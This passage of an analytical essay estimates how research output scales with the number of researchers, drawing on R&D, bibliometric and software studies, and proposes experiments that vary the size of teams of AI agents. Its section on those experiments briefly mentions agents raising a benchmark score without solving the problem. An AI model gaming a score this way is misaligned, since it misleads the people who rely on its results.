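| American productivity | Spending divided by wages | 1.33 | −0.3 to 2.9 |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishing authors | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| SAT solvers | Publishing authors | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | Publishing authors | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

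The ranges cover 95 percent in the first two rows and 90 percent in the rest. The last four estimates are all above 1, but they are not good evidence that researchers become more productive as their number grows. The estimates started from an assumed median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.08 to 12.7, and one observation per field moved lambda only a little. They also leave out computing power. If researchers had more of it each year, the model counts its contribution as theirs, which makes lambda look higher than it is.

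### Comparing firms and countries

Data from many firms or countries avoid most of the identification problem. Two companies in the same industry in the same year face roughly the same state of technology, so differences in how hard ideas are to find largely cancel out. If one company spends ten times as much on research as the other and files twice as many patents, lambda is about 0.3, because 10^0.3 ≈ 2.

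An appendix to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the exponent on research input, several of them from equations that relate patents to research. For the United States, Kortum (1993) estimated 0.12 to 0.30, and Hall and colleagues (1988) estimated 0.16 to 0.34. Porter and Stern estimated 0.20 to 0.85 for the mostly rich OECD countries, depending on how they accounted for ideas that spread between countries. Abdih and Joutz estimated 0.21. The ranges cover only best estimates and don't include statistical uncertainty.

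Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, with an average exponent of around 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. At a lambda of 0.2, 100 times as many researchers make progress only 2.5 times as fast.

These values are well below the 0.4 to 0.7 that AI forecasters tend to use, and there are good reasons to think they are too low. Spending is an imperfect measure of research, and errors in measuring an input usually pull its estimated exponent towards zero. Patent counts are also an odd measure of discovery. Kortum's *A Model of Research Patenting and Productivity Growth* addresses why American research employment and productivity both grew while the rate of patenting stayed relatively flat. Kortum argues that patentable inventions became harder to find, but each patent remained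 a percentage improvement on existing techniques, so a constant number of patents could support steady growth. A comparison of research employment and patenting alone would miss this growth and suggest that extra researchers produce almost no patents. Changes in patent law also alter the count without changing the research.

Comparisons between firms can err in the other direction. A company that doubles its research may win some patents that a rival would otherwise have filed a few months later. The company's output then rises by more than the industry's, so the estimate misses part of the duplication. The company's exponent is relevant to one laboratory's pace against its competitors, but it is too high for the progress of AI as a whole.

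### Tax credits, grants and the social return

Companies spend more on research when they have good ideas, so even a careful comparison may confuse the effect of spending with the quality of the ideas. Economists usually address this with an instrument, which is something that changes research spending for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. Examples include a tax credit that only firms below a certain size can claim and a grant that some applicants narrowly miss. If the firms that qualify spend 50 percent more on research and file 20 percent more patents, the implied lambda is about 0.45.

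In the meta-analysis, estimates of lambda that use instruments tend to be higher than the rest, which suggests that ordinary comparisons overstate the penalty. However, instruments usually make estimates noisier, and suitable ones can be hard to find. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish but found no suitable variable with enough data. Tax credits raise a further difficulty, since firms may relabel ordinary spending as research to claim them. Recorded spending then rises without any additional research, which makes the estimate of lambda too low.

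The return on research spending could in principle also give an estimate of lambda. In the equation for progress, 1 percent more research makes progress lambda percent faster, so an extra dollar produces lambda times as much as the average dollar. Dividing the return on the extra dollar by the return on the average dollar would therefore give lambda. In practice, economists have estimated the return to extra research and used it to judge whether society spends enough. Jones and Williams found in earlier work that the best level of research investment is at least four times the actual level.

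This doesn't imply a light penalty, because research can have a high social return despite heavy duplication. Inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions, and later researchers build on them for free. Jones and Williams note that one can't tell from the fourfold figure which of these forces produces it. In their 1999 model, which includes the penalty explicitly, society still spends too little on research unless the penalty is extremely strong and interest rates are very high. Because the model predicts underinvestment for most values of lambda, evidence of underinvestment doesn't help choose between those values.

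### Wages and hundredfold jumps

Rising salaries can look like a parallelization penalty, as Davidson noted in defending his 2023 model, so they distort estimates that measure research input by spending. Suppose the true lambda is 0.7 and doubling a country's research budget raises scientists' salaries by 20 percent. The doubled budget then buys only 1.67 times as much research labour, progress speeds up by 43 percent instead of 62 percent, and an economist who ignores salaries estimates a lambda of 0.52. Consistent with this, the meta-analysis found higher exponents in studies that measured research input by labour.

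Bloom and colleagues correct for wage increases by dividing spending by wages. Erdil and colleagues point out that this correction is incomplete, because the next researcher to join a field may be less productive than the average one already there. Neither effect applies to copies of an AI, so forecasters should adjust estimates based on human spending upwards before using them for AI researchers, though it is unclear by how much.

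The other limit is that these estimates come from smaller and slower increases. American research input grew by about 5 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, or roughly 30-fold over 66 years, and testing on Stockfish grew about eightfold in a decade. In both cases people had time to adjust, for example by opening new fields and building tools that let more researchers work without repeating each other. A company that adds 100 times as many AI researchers within a few months would have much less time to adjust, and might face a heavier penalty at first than any of these estimates imply.

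Even if lambda stayed the same, small errors in estimating it would matter far more for large increases in research input. Across the Stockfish range of 0.24 to 0.55, doubling the input makes progress between 1.2 and 1.5 times as fast, while a hundredfold increase makes it between 3 and 12 times as fast.

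## Estimating the penalty from scientific teams and duplicated discoveries

Growth data cover all research as one total, but papers and patents list the people who produced them, so they can help show where the penalty arises. They can be used to study both how much more a team produces when it grows and how much more a field produces when more teams join it.

Suppose that a team of n people produces n^a times as much as one person, and that a field with T such teams produces T^b times as much as a field with one. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, a field that grows to 100 times as many researchers produces 10 times as much if it only makes its teams bigger, about 40 times as much if it only adds teams of the same size, and about 20 times as much if it has 10 times as many teams, each 10 times as big. Lambda for the whole field could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, depending on how much of the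 growth goes into bigger teams.

### What a larger team produces

Teams now write most scientific papers. Among 19.9 million articles in the Web of Science database, the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Over the same period, the share of social science papers with more than one author rose from 17.5 to 51.5 percent.

Team papers also receive more citations. In science and engineering, they averaged 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By the end of the period, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. Two-author papers received 1.30 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. If citations measured output, the team-size exponent a would have been 0.38 in the 1950s and 0.80 in the 1990s.

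These exponents aren't lambda, and they rest on a loose comparison of citations per paper, which ignores how long each paper took. A pair may finish a paper in half the time one author needs, or may take longer. Researchers also choose their teams, so differences in ability can distort the comparison. Suppose working in pairs has no effect, but strong researchers, whose papers get 20 citations each, prefer to work in pairs, while weaker ones, whose papers get 10, work alone. Pairs would then appear twice as productive.

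Citations also measure attention, which is different from progress. A team has more colleagues and gives more talks than a single author, so more people hear about its work. Its members also write more later papers that can cite that work, though removing self-citations reduces the team advantage by only 5 to 10 percent.

Following the same scientists for many years addresses part of the selection problem. In *Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015) used data on the yearly research activity of 661 MIT faculty members over 31 years. They assumed that each scientist chose collaborations to maximize credit, measured in citations, after allowing for the drawbacks of working together.

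Whether large teams look wasteful depends on how the profession divides credit. In *Scientific Teamwork*, Gans and Murray (2016) explain that if each of n authors gets 1/n of the credit, joining a team of more than three was on average a bad choice for a scientist. Larger teams seemed to waste a lot of time and draw people away from other projects. Yet scientists kept joining them for decades, so either they kept making the same mistake or they expected more than 1/n of the credit. The rule that best explained their behaviour gave each author 1/√n of the credit, so each of four authors gets half and the shares add up to credit for two papers.

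This rule gives a rough value for a. If each member of a team of n gets 1/√n of the team's credit, and an hour of work earns a scientist the same credit in a team of any size, then the team must collect √n times as many citations as one person working alone. That is an exponent of 0.5, so doubling the number of people raises output by 41 percent. The estimate assumes that scientists chose their team sizes well, and it doesn't account for the possibility that they save their best projects for the biggest teams.

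Gans and Murray also point out that when coauthors' shares of the credit for a paper add up to more than 100%, scientists write together even where separate papers would be more efficient. Human teams may therefore be larger than they should be. Copies of an AI have no careers to advance, so a laboratory could use whatever team size works best and would probably lose less to coordination than these scientists did.

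### Whether large teams make different discoveries

Some of the loss in large teams might be in the kind of work they do. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that large teams mostly develop existing ideas, while small teams more often disrupt them.

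Their measure, the disruption index, sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper in question but none of the works it cites, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the earlier works. The index is:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index is 1 if everyone who cites the paper cites none of its predecessors, and −1 if everyone cites both. If F is 6, B is 4 and R is 10, the index is 0.1.

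A long reference list lowers the index even if the discovery is the same. With more references, a later paper that cites the discovery is more likely to also cite at least one of them, which moves it from F to B, and many more papers fall into R. If F became 3, B became 7 and R became 70, the index would be −0.05. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that larger teams cite more references, and that the average index turns negative at about 11 references. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size.

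Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defend the 2019 result against Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, who had found a positive effect of team size on disruption after controlling for the number of references and citations. Lin and colleagues reproduced this positive effect only when they counted citations over five years or less after publication. With ten years or more, the effect became negative again, which they attribute to small teams' work taking longer to be noticed.

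The length of the period doesn't explain Huang and Xie's result, because their adjusted data showed a positive relationship for every period from 2 to 30 years. One group adjusts for references by regression and the other by deletion. Deletion also changes which predecessors a paper is compared with. Others doubt that the effect matters, whether positive or negative. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024), an analysis of 7.8 million articles, finds a net effect of team size at the level of noise. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) calls the debate unsettled.

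Huang and Xie also built a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. In all six collections they tried, it ranks a prize-winning or otherwise celebrated paper above an ordinary one at least 94 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 79 percent for the old index. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the citations to a highly cited paper easily outnumber those to any one of its references. Celebrated papers and papers by large teams both have many citations, so the new index may partly be counting citations again.

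Neither side's result implies a light penalty. The average score on the new index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Even if a paper's contribution to knowledge were proportional to its score, a team of ten would have to write 7.6 times as many papers as one person to match ten people working alone. The dispute is about whether larger teams' papers are slightly more or slightly less original, but lambda depends on how much a team produces relative to its size.

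### The burden of knowledge

Teams have grown, even if extra members add little. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose growth model supplied the equation for progress) has proposed an explanation he calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, and most do both. Narrow specialists can't solve broad problems alone, so they form teams.

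Mathematics fits this explanation well. The share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 percent between 1955 and 2000, and expensive laboratories can't be the reason because mathematicians need little equipment. Cheaper communication and looser customs about who counts as an author may also have contributed.

The burden of knowledge grows as technology advances, so it belongs mainly in beta. A forecaster who lowers lambda because teams have doubled in size while papers have not become twice as good may be counting the same effect twice.

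Much of the burden disappears for an AI model that has already learned many fields. A company trains the model once and every copy starts with the same knowledge, whereas each human generation has to study from the beginning. One copy can also combine chemistry and statistics without finding a colleague. But some knowledge is not in the training data, such as a company's own code, last week's results and failed experiments. Each copy has to read this material and can hold only a limited amount in context at once, so copies may still need to specialise by project.

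AI researchers without the burden of knowledge also lose one benefit of working in teams. A chemist and a statistician together know things that neither knows alone, which probably explains some of the 1.74-fold citation advantage of two-author papers. A second copy of the same model adds no expertise, though it may have different ideas. So each copy may be far more productive than a human specialist, but adding a second copy may help less than adding a second human.

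### How AI may change the size of teams

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory in which one leader supplies judgment and the other members carry out the work. Output is J^(1−θ) × X^θ, where J is the leader's judgment, X is the amount of work carried out, and θ determines how strongly output rises with X. If θ is 0.6, doubling X with J fixed raises output by 52 percent.

Theta acts like a parallelization exponent inside one laboratory. The penalty arises because the leader has to spread the same attention over more work. If AI also supplied the judgment, J and X could double together, which would double output. Fourie assumes that theta lies between 0.4 and 0.8 rather than estimating it, so its similarity to the lambdas that AI forecasters use is not evidence for those lambdas.

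AI makes work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also does tasks that people used to do, so the number of people can rise or fall. Suppose that theta is 0.6 and that AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. Automating half of the tasks makes the number of human team members 2.2 times as large as before. This number peaks at 6.5 times its original size when 93 percent of tasks are automated, and falls to 2.5 times at 99 percent. When AI does all of the tasks, only the leader remains. The laboratory then does 316 times as much work as at the start but produces only 32 times as much output, because it still has only one person's judgment.

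Fourie expects fields with little physical work to peak first, and uses both theoretical computer science and algebra and number theory as test cases. If AI's capabilities alone set the pace, the median date for a team whose work AI can fully automate is early 2027. Allowing for slow adoption moves it to mid-2028. These dates depend on using the length of software tasks AI can complete to estimate which research tasks it can do, and Fourie presents them as the least secure part of the argument. In simulations where adoption levels off between 80 and 100 percent, teams peak only half the time.

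There is no sign of the effect yet. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints (papers posted before journal publication) up to the end of 2025, and found no detectable difference in team size between researchers whose work was more exposed to AI and those whose work was less exposed. The model predicts this if hardly anyone was using AI to do research, and in a survey from early 2026 only 20 percent of 1,260 quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents.

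If Fourie is right, author counts will soon stop measuring research effort. If a mathematician directs 50 agents and publishes alone, an estimate of lambda that uses authors as the input would attribute the agents' work to one person.

### When two teams find the same thing

Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study of team size, told UChicago News in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should support many smaller and largely disconnected efforts, because most attempts to make a major discovery fail. This advice concerns the number of teams rather than their size. The drawback is that disconnected teams can't easily avoid doing the same work.

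Duplicated discovery is hard to count because two papers on the same subject are rarely identical. Structural biology is an exception. Its researchers deposit the three-dimensional protein shapes they work out in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so we can tell when two teams were racing to solve the same one. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to study teams that were "scooped", meaning that a rival published first. Scooped teams usually still published, but in less prestigious journals and with fewer citations. Hill and Stein also found that teams rushed the most promising proteins, which attracted the most competition, and produced lower-quality structures. Racing can therefore waste effort even when only one team finishes.

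Citations to a scooped team's paper don't measure how much its work added. Scientists may cite both papers out of fairness, or because the second confirms the first. Teams that give up after being scooped may leave no record, so a count of published duplicates is too low.

Suppose a field has 100 teams that each complete one project. Eighty find something that nobody else finds, and the other 20 form ten pairs with the same result. The field makes 90 distinct discoveries, so it loses 10 percent of its effort to duplication. In a survey asking whether another team had reached the same result, 20 percent of teams would say yes, which is twice the true loss. If the losing team in each pair heard about its rival halfway through and stopped, the loss would be only about 5 percent.

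Lambda depends on how quickly the share of lost effort rises as teams are added, so an accurate figure for that share at one field size is not enough to estimate lambda. If a field lost 10 percent of its effort at every size, twice as many teams would make twice as many discoveries, and lambda would be 1. Estimating lambda requires either data from fields of different sizes or a model of how teams choose their problems.

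In a simple model, each team picks one of M open problems at random and solves it. If there are x teams per problem on average, a fraction of about e^(−x) of the problems have no team, so the field makes about M × (1 − e^(−x)) distinct discoveries.

| Teams per open problem | Share of results that repeat another | Discoveries with twice as many teams | λ for that doubling | Discoveries with 100 times as many teams |
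|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.9 times | 0.93 | 10.5 times |
| 0.2 | 9% | 1.8 times | 0.86 | 5.5 times |
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.6 times | 0.68 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 37% | 1.4 times | 0.45 | 1.6 times |

A field where 9 percent of results are repeats would have a lambda of 0.86 for the next doubling. Over a hundredfold increase, the same field would have an average lambda of only 0.37, because it would run out of problems.

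The model is too pessimistic in keeping the number of problems fixed, because discoveries open up new problems and a much larger field would also take on questions that nobody now has time for. It is too optimistic in letting teams choose problems at random, since Hill and Stein's protein study suggests that teams crowd into the most promising work.

A company that runs all its own AI researchers could avoid random choice by assigning each team a different problem. In the second row of the table, this would recover the lost 9 percent and keep lambda at 1 until the company had five times as many teams. With 100 times as many teams, there would be 20 for every problem, and assigning them wouldn't help. The duplication rate among today's teams is therefore a reasonable guide to the next doubling, but the effect of a hundredfold increase depends mainly on the number of problems worth working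 on, which duplicate counts don't measure.

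## Estimating the penalty from software projects

Scientific teams lose effort partly by pursuing the same result. In a software project, a manager normally assigns each part of the program to one person or team, so most of the loss comes from coordination and steps that can't be divided. Programmers also leave detailed records of who changed what and when, and much of AI research is programming. Estimates of the exponent from these records range from below 0.2 to above 1.3, mostly because researchers disagree about how to measure team size.

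### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, he also called this an "outrageous oversimplification". The law applies to late projects where newcomers need training from the existing team and the remaining work can't be divided cleanly.

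Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes from Brooks's example of a job planned for three people over four months. The first month's work takes them two months, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work, and five people have one month to do the remaining seven.

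If training were the only overhead, the five would finish after 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five. But splitting a three-part job into five parts also wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. The extra people delay the project, as Brooks's law predicts, only if splitting adds more than three person-months of extra work. A new copy of an AI could probably read a project's code and notes within minutes, so it would avoid most of the training, but the job would still have to be split.

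Brooks's other argument concerns communication. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. Suppose that keeping up with each colleague takes 1 percent of a person's week, or about 24 minutes. Each person then spends 9 percent of the week on communication in a team of 10 and 99 percent in a team of 100, so the team of 100 gets as much done as one person working alone. Output peaks at about 50 people, who do the work of about 25. No single lambda fits this example, because the exponent starts close to 1 and turns negative beyond about 50 people.

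Large projects remain workable because most pairs of people never need to talk. The university course notes *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels* recommend dividing a project into subprojects whose managers handle most of the contact with other groups. If 100 people split into ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 495 communicating pairs instead of 4,950. The penalty then depends on how well the work divides into parts that rarely affect each other.

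### What effort models imply

The best-known formula for predicting how much work a program will take is COCOMO, which Barry Boehm fitted to records of completed projects and published in 1981. In COCOMO, effort is proportional to the size of the program raised to a power b, which ranges from 1.05 for small teams on familiar work to 1.20 for projects with tight technical constraints. At 1.20, a program twice as large takes 2.3 times as much effort.

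Converting b into an exponent of output on staff takes four steps:

1. Effort E, in person-months, is proportional to S^b, where S is the size of the program.
2. Effort is also the number of staff multiplied by the duration, so E = n × T.
3. If every project took the same time, S would be proportional to n^(1/b). The exponent would be 0.95 when b is 1.05, and 0.83 when b is 1.20.
4. Larger projects take longer. COCOMO makes T proportional to E^d, with d equal to 0.38 for the easiest projects and 0.32 for the hardest. Staff is then proportional to E^(1−d) and output per month, S/T, to E^(1/b−d), so the exponent is (1/b − d) / (1 − d).

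The last formula gives an exponent of 0.92 for the easiest projects and 0.75 for the hardest. With 100 times as many staff, monthly output would rise about 70-fold and 32-fold, respectively.

These penalties are mild, but they come from comparing large projects with small ones, each on its normal schedule. Putting more people on the same project to finish it sooner carries a larger penalty. In COCOMO II, the later version of the model, finishing in three quarters of the normal time takes 43 percent more effort. That requires 1.9 times as many staff for a 1.33-fold speed-up, an exponent of 0.45. The model has no setting for anything faster.

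An AI company could use extra copies to open new, independent lines of research, where the exponents of 0.75 to 0.92 are the closer guide, or to finish the same next model sooner, where 0.45 is closer. Neither estimate accounts for duplication, which matters more in research than in writing software to a specification.

Other industry data don't clearly confirm even the mild penalty. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes a study in which Lavazza and colleagues discarded more than half of a large set of company records for poor quality. In most cases, it was unclear from the remaining records whether productivity rose or fell with project size. Java projects seemed to become more productive as they grew, and projects in the older language PL/I less so.

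### The dispute over open-source teams

Open-source projects publish their code and its full history, so anyone can compare output with the number of contributors. Two groups with links to ETH Zurich made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More*, studied 164 software projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits (saved batches of changes) with the number of people who made any. Commits grew as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5.

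One of their explanations is that a few people do most of the work in open source, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers who contribute more than r commits falls in proportion to 1/r^μ, and μ is below 1, total output grows as the number of developers to the power 1/μ. For Apache, μ was 0.92, which predicts an exponent of 1.09, so exceptional contributors explain only a small part of the measured exponent of 1.5. Identical AI copies would gain even less from this effect, since adding more of them doesn't raise the chance of including an unusually productive one.

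Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) examined 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each, counting anyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as a team member. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that commits per team member fell as team size to the power −0.75, and the amount of text edited per member fell as team size to the power −0.86. Multiplying by team size gives total output, which grows as team size to the power 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for edited text. Doubling the team would then produce 19 percent more commits.

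Much of this loss comes from counting people who had stopped working. Output per *active* developer fell much more slowly with team size, with exponents of −0.24 for commits and −0.36 for edited text. The two sets of figures imply that the number of people active in a given week grew roughly as the square root of team size, so a team 100 times as large had only about ten times as many people at work. Active developers are the better comparison for AI researchers, because a company's AI copies, unlike volunteers, work for as long as the company runs them. As the number of active developers grew, total output rose with exponents of roughly 0.5 for commits and 0.3 for edited text. These estimates are rough, because the fitted relationships explained only 8 to 44 percent of the variation.

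Both sides at first blamed their disagreement on the choice of projects, since 134 of Sornette and colleagues' 164 projects had fewer than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman tested this by applying each method to both sets of projects. The table shows how many projects had output that grew faster than team size.

| Method | Sornette and colleagues' projects | Scholtes and colleagues' projects |
|---|---|---|
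| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| The same, including statistically weak results | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| The same, ignoring each project's first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The two studies' methods explain more of their disagreement than their choice of projects does. Sornette and colleagues averaged only over periods in which the relationship between team size and output was statistically strong, which removed most of the exponents near zero and raised the average. Scholtes and colleagues included the first months of each project, when a developer often uploads code written earlier in private. The upload looks like a large amount of work done quickly by a tiny team, which makes later, larger teams look unproductive. Correcting both problems and using all the projects reduced the gap between the two methods from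 99 percentage points to 49.

The length of the windows may explain some of the rest, though Gut and Goldman left this for future work. The method counts only people who commit within a five-day window, so a busy week raises both measured team size and output. In a team of ten, for example, two people might make one commit each in a quiet week, and eight might make four each in the week before a release. Active developers would rise 4-fold and commits 16-fold, giving an exponent of 2 even though nobody had joined the team. An exponent above 1 from this method is therefore weak evidence that larger teams are more productive.

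The study with the most careful sample, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), found a strong fall in output per person as teams grew, on several measures of output. About 59 percent of the active collaborative projects the researchers identified on the code-sharing site GitHub had only two to four developers, so a random sample would provide little evidence about large teams. They instead drew 201 projects from ten size brackets, up to 1,711 developers. They traced the fall to changes in how people worked together. Developers were less productive in projects where they more often had to edit code that somebody else had written.

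The exception was teams of fewer than about 20, whose output per person rose slightly as they grew. Sornette and colleagues also found that their exponent fell to about 1 or less beyond 30 to 50 active developers. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about small teams, and neither has evidence that a laboratory with thousands of researchers would avoid the penalty.

### Where the figure of 0.4 comes from

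In the comments on Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment about slow corporations, Greenblatt said he used a lambda of 0.4 for 50 times as many workers because it was about the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed it came from studies of software engineering but did not name them.

The closest published match to Greenblatt's figure is Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.39 for the chess program Stockfish, though that exponent applies to tests, not developers. COCOMO II's 0.45 for rushed projects and the 0.3 to 0.5 for active open-source developers are also close, but they come from conversions that the original studies did not make. Greenblatt may have had Stockfish in mind. If so, a forecaster who cites both his figure and the Stockfish estimate would be counting the same evidence twice.

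The literature also includes harsher values than 0.4. Many comparisons of companies' research spending and patents give about 0.2, and the uncorrected open-source exponents go down to 0.14, so 0.4 has no clear support as an upper limit on the penalty.

However, it is hard to believe that the exponent is 0.4 all the way up from one person. As a participant in another online discussion of the figure pointed out, that would mean 1,000 engineers achieve only as much as one engineer working 16 times as fast. Between 100 and 1,000 engineers, the same exponent means that 1,000 engineers achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is much more plausible. A forecaster who uses 0.4 should therefore apply it only to increases from the size of an existing laboratory.

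### More code without as many releases

AI coding tools now make it possible to test what happens when one stage of software development expands much faster than the others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

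The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, usually after someone else has reviewed them.

| Measure of output | Change after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
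| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. The developers may have put more into each release, but the study also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, with no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. It could not determine whether the additional apps were worse or users needed longer to find them.

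Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that neither can replace much of the other. If the two count equally at the start, doubling the code while human effort stays fixed raises total output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

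Someone who observed only that first doubling would estimate an exponent of 0.28 and predict a 3.6-fold gain from 100 times as much code, when the true limit would be 1.26-fold. A constant exponent fitted to small increases can therefore be far too optimistic if some human step stays fixed. But the same figures would be too pessimistic for a laboratory whose AI systems also review and release the code, because those steps would then grow with the rest.

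A second study suggests that companies can move the limit, at least for a while. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company nearly did so in the tenth month. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising with use. Pull requests also got larger, so engineers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

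The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled too. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. The share of changes that developers later undid and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat, so lighter human review had not visibly damaged the code by April 2026. Some harms, such as engineers understanding less of their own program, could take longer to appear. The company had unlimited access to the tools, and its staff chose when to start using them, so He and colleagues regard the gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

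Replacing human review matters more as the number of code changes grows. If engineers spent a fifth of their time reviewing code, and each change took as long to review as before, they could handle at most five times as many changes, even if they did nothing but review. A company that wanted 100 times as many would have to let AI systems check most of them.

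## Measuring the penalty in teams of AI agents

A laboratory can give the same problem and starting files to one AI agent and to a team of a hundred, then compare their progress after a day. Nobody can rerun a human project this way with different numbers of people, so the records of scientists and programmers leave much room for dispute. Several groups have varied the size of agent teams, though none set out to measure lambda. Their results range from large gains to large losses, depending mostly on the task.

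Company-wide figures are a poor substitute for such an experiment. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in its pace of development. The modest gain could reflect a very heavy penalty, since Anthropic was already running about 30,000 agents at a time in August. But it may instead come from the weakness of each agent, since Anthropic also considers the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

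### The direct test

In the design Phil Trammell has called for, teams of 1, 10, 100 and perhaps 1,000 agents get the same research problem and the same amount of time, and the experimenters compare their progress. A good problem would be the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Each team would start from the same training program and have 24 hours to make it faster. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a constrained version of the Speedrun as one of five tasks for judging whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research.

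Experimenters should give every agent the same number of tokens per hour, whatever the size of its team. Otherwise, members of a large team may do badly only because each has fewer tokens to think with. Experimenters should also let a single agent work until it has used as many tokens as a whole team. If the lone agent takes ten times as long as a team of ten to reach the same result, the team has no parallelization penalty. If it takes only three times as long, seven tenths of the team's tokens were wasted.

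A test that measures lambda alone should give 100 agents 100 times as many chips for experiments as one agent. A second version would give every team the same total number of chips, as in a software intelligence explosion. The exponent from this version would probably be lower, because it would reflect both the parallelization penalty and the shortage of chips.

The experimenters also have to rerun each team's best result before counting it. Suppose every agent tests one useless change, and random variation between training runs moves the result by about 1 percent. On average, a single agent will see no gain, but the best of 10 results will look like a gain of 1.5 percent and the best of 100 like a gain of 2.5 percent. Counting these gains would overstate the progress of large teams. Agents can also find ways to raise a score without solving the problem, and a larger team has more chances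 to find one.

Experiments should measure progress in a unit without a ceiling, such as the number of times the team has doubled the program's speed. Many benchmarks report the percentage of problems solved. If a single agent already solves 90 percent, a team can raise the score by at most 10 points, even if it works ten times as fast. Each team size also needs several runs, because a lucky idea in the first hour can determine the result of a single run.

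None of this would be expensive for a leading AI company. Five 24-hour runs at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 100 agents) would take 13,320 agent-hours, which is about 27 minutes of work for Anthropic's 30,000 agents. The chips for the agents' experiments would cost extra.

### From a speed-up to an exponent

If a team with n times as many agents makes progress S times as fast, then S = n^λ, and therefore:

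λ = log(S) / log(n)

If 10 agents work four times as fast as one, lambda is 0.60. If 100 agents work ten times as fast as one, the average lambda from 1 to 100 agents is 0.50, but the step from 10 to 100 agents only raises speed 2.5-fold, a lambda of 0.40. For a company that already employs thousands of researchers, lambda at the top of the range matters most.

The safest way to measure S is to compare how long the teams take to reach the same result. Comparing how far they get in the same time underestimates S, because the faster team soon faces harder problems. Suppose lambda and beta are both 0.5, and one agent makes the program 1.21 times as efficient in a day. The equation for progress then implies that 100 agents make it 4 times as efficient in the same day. That is 2 doublings against 0.28, or 7.3 times as much progress, which gives a lambda of only 0.43. But the 100 agents reached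 1.21 after 2.4 hours, a tenth of the lone agent's time, which gives the correct lambda of 0.5.

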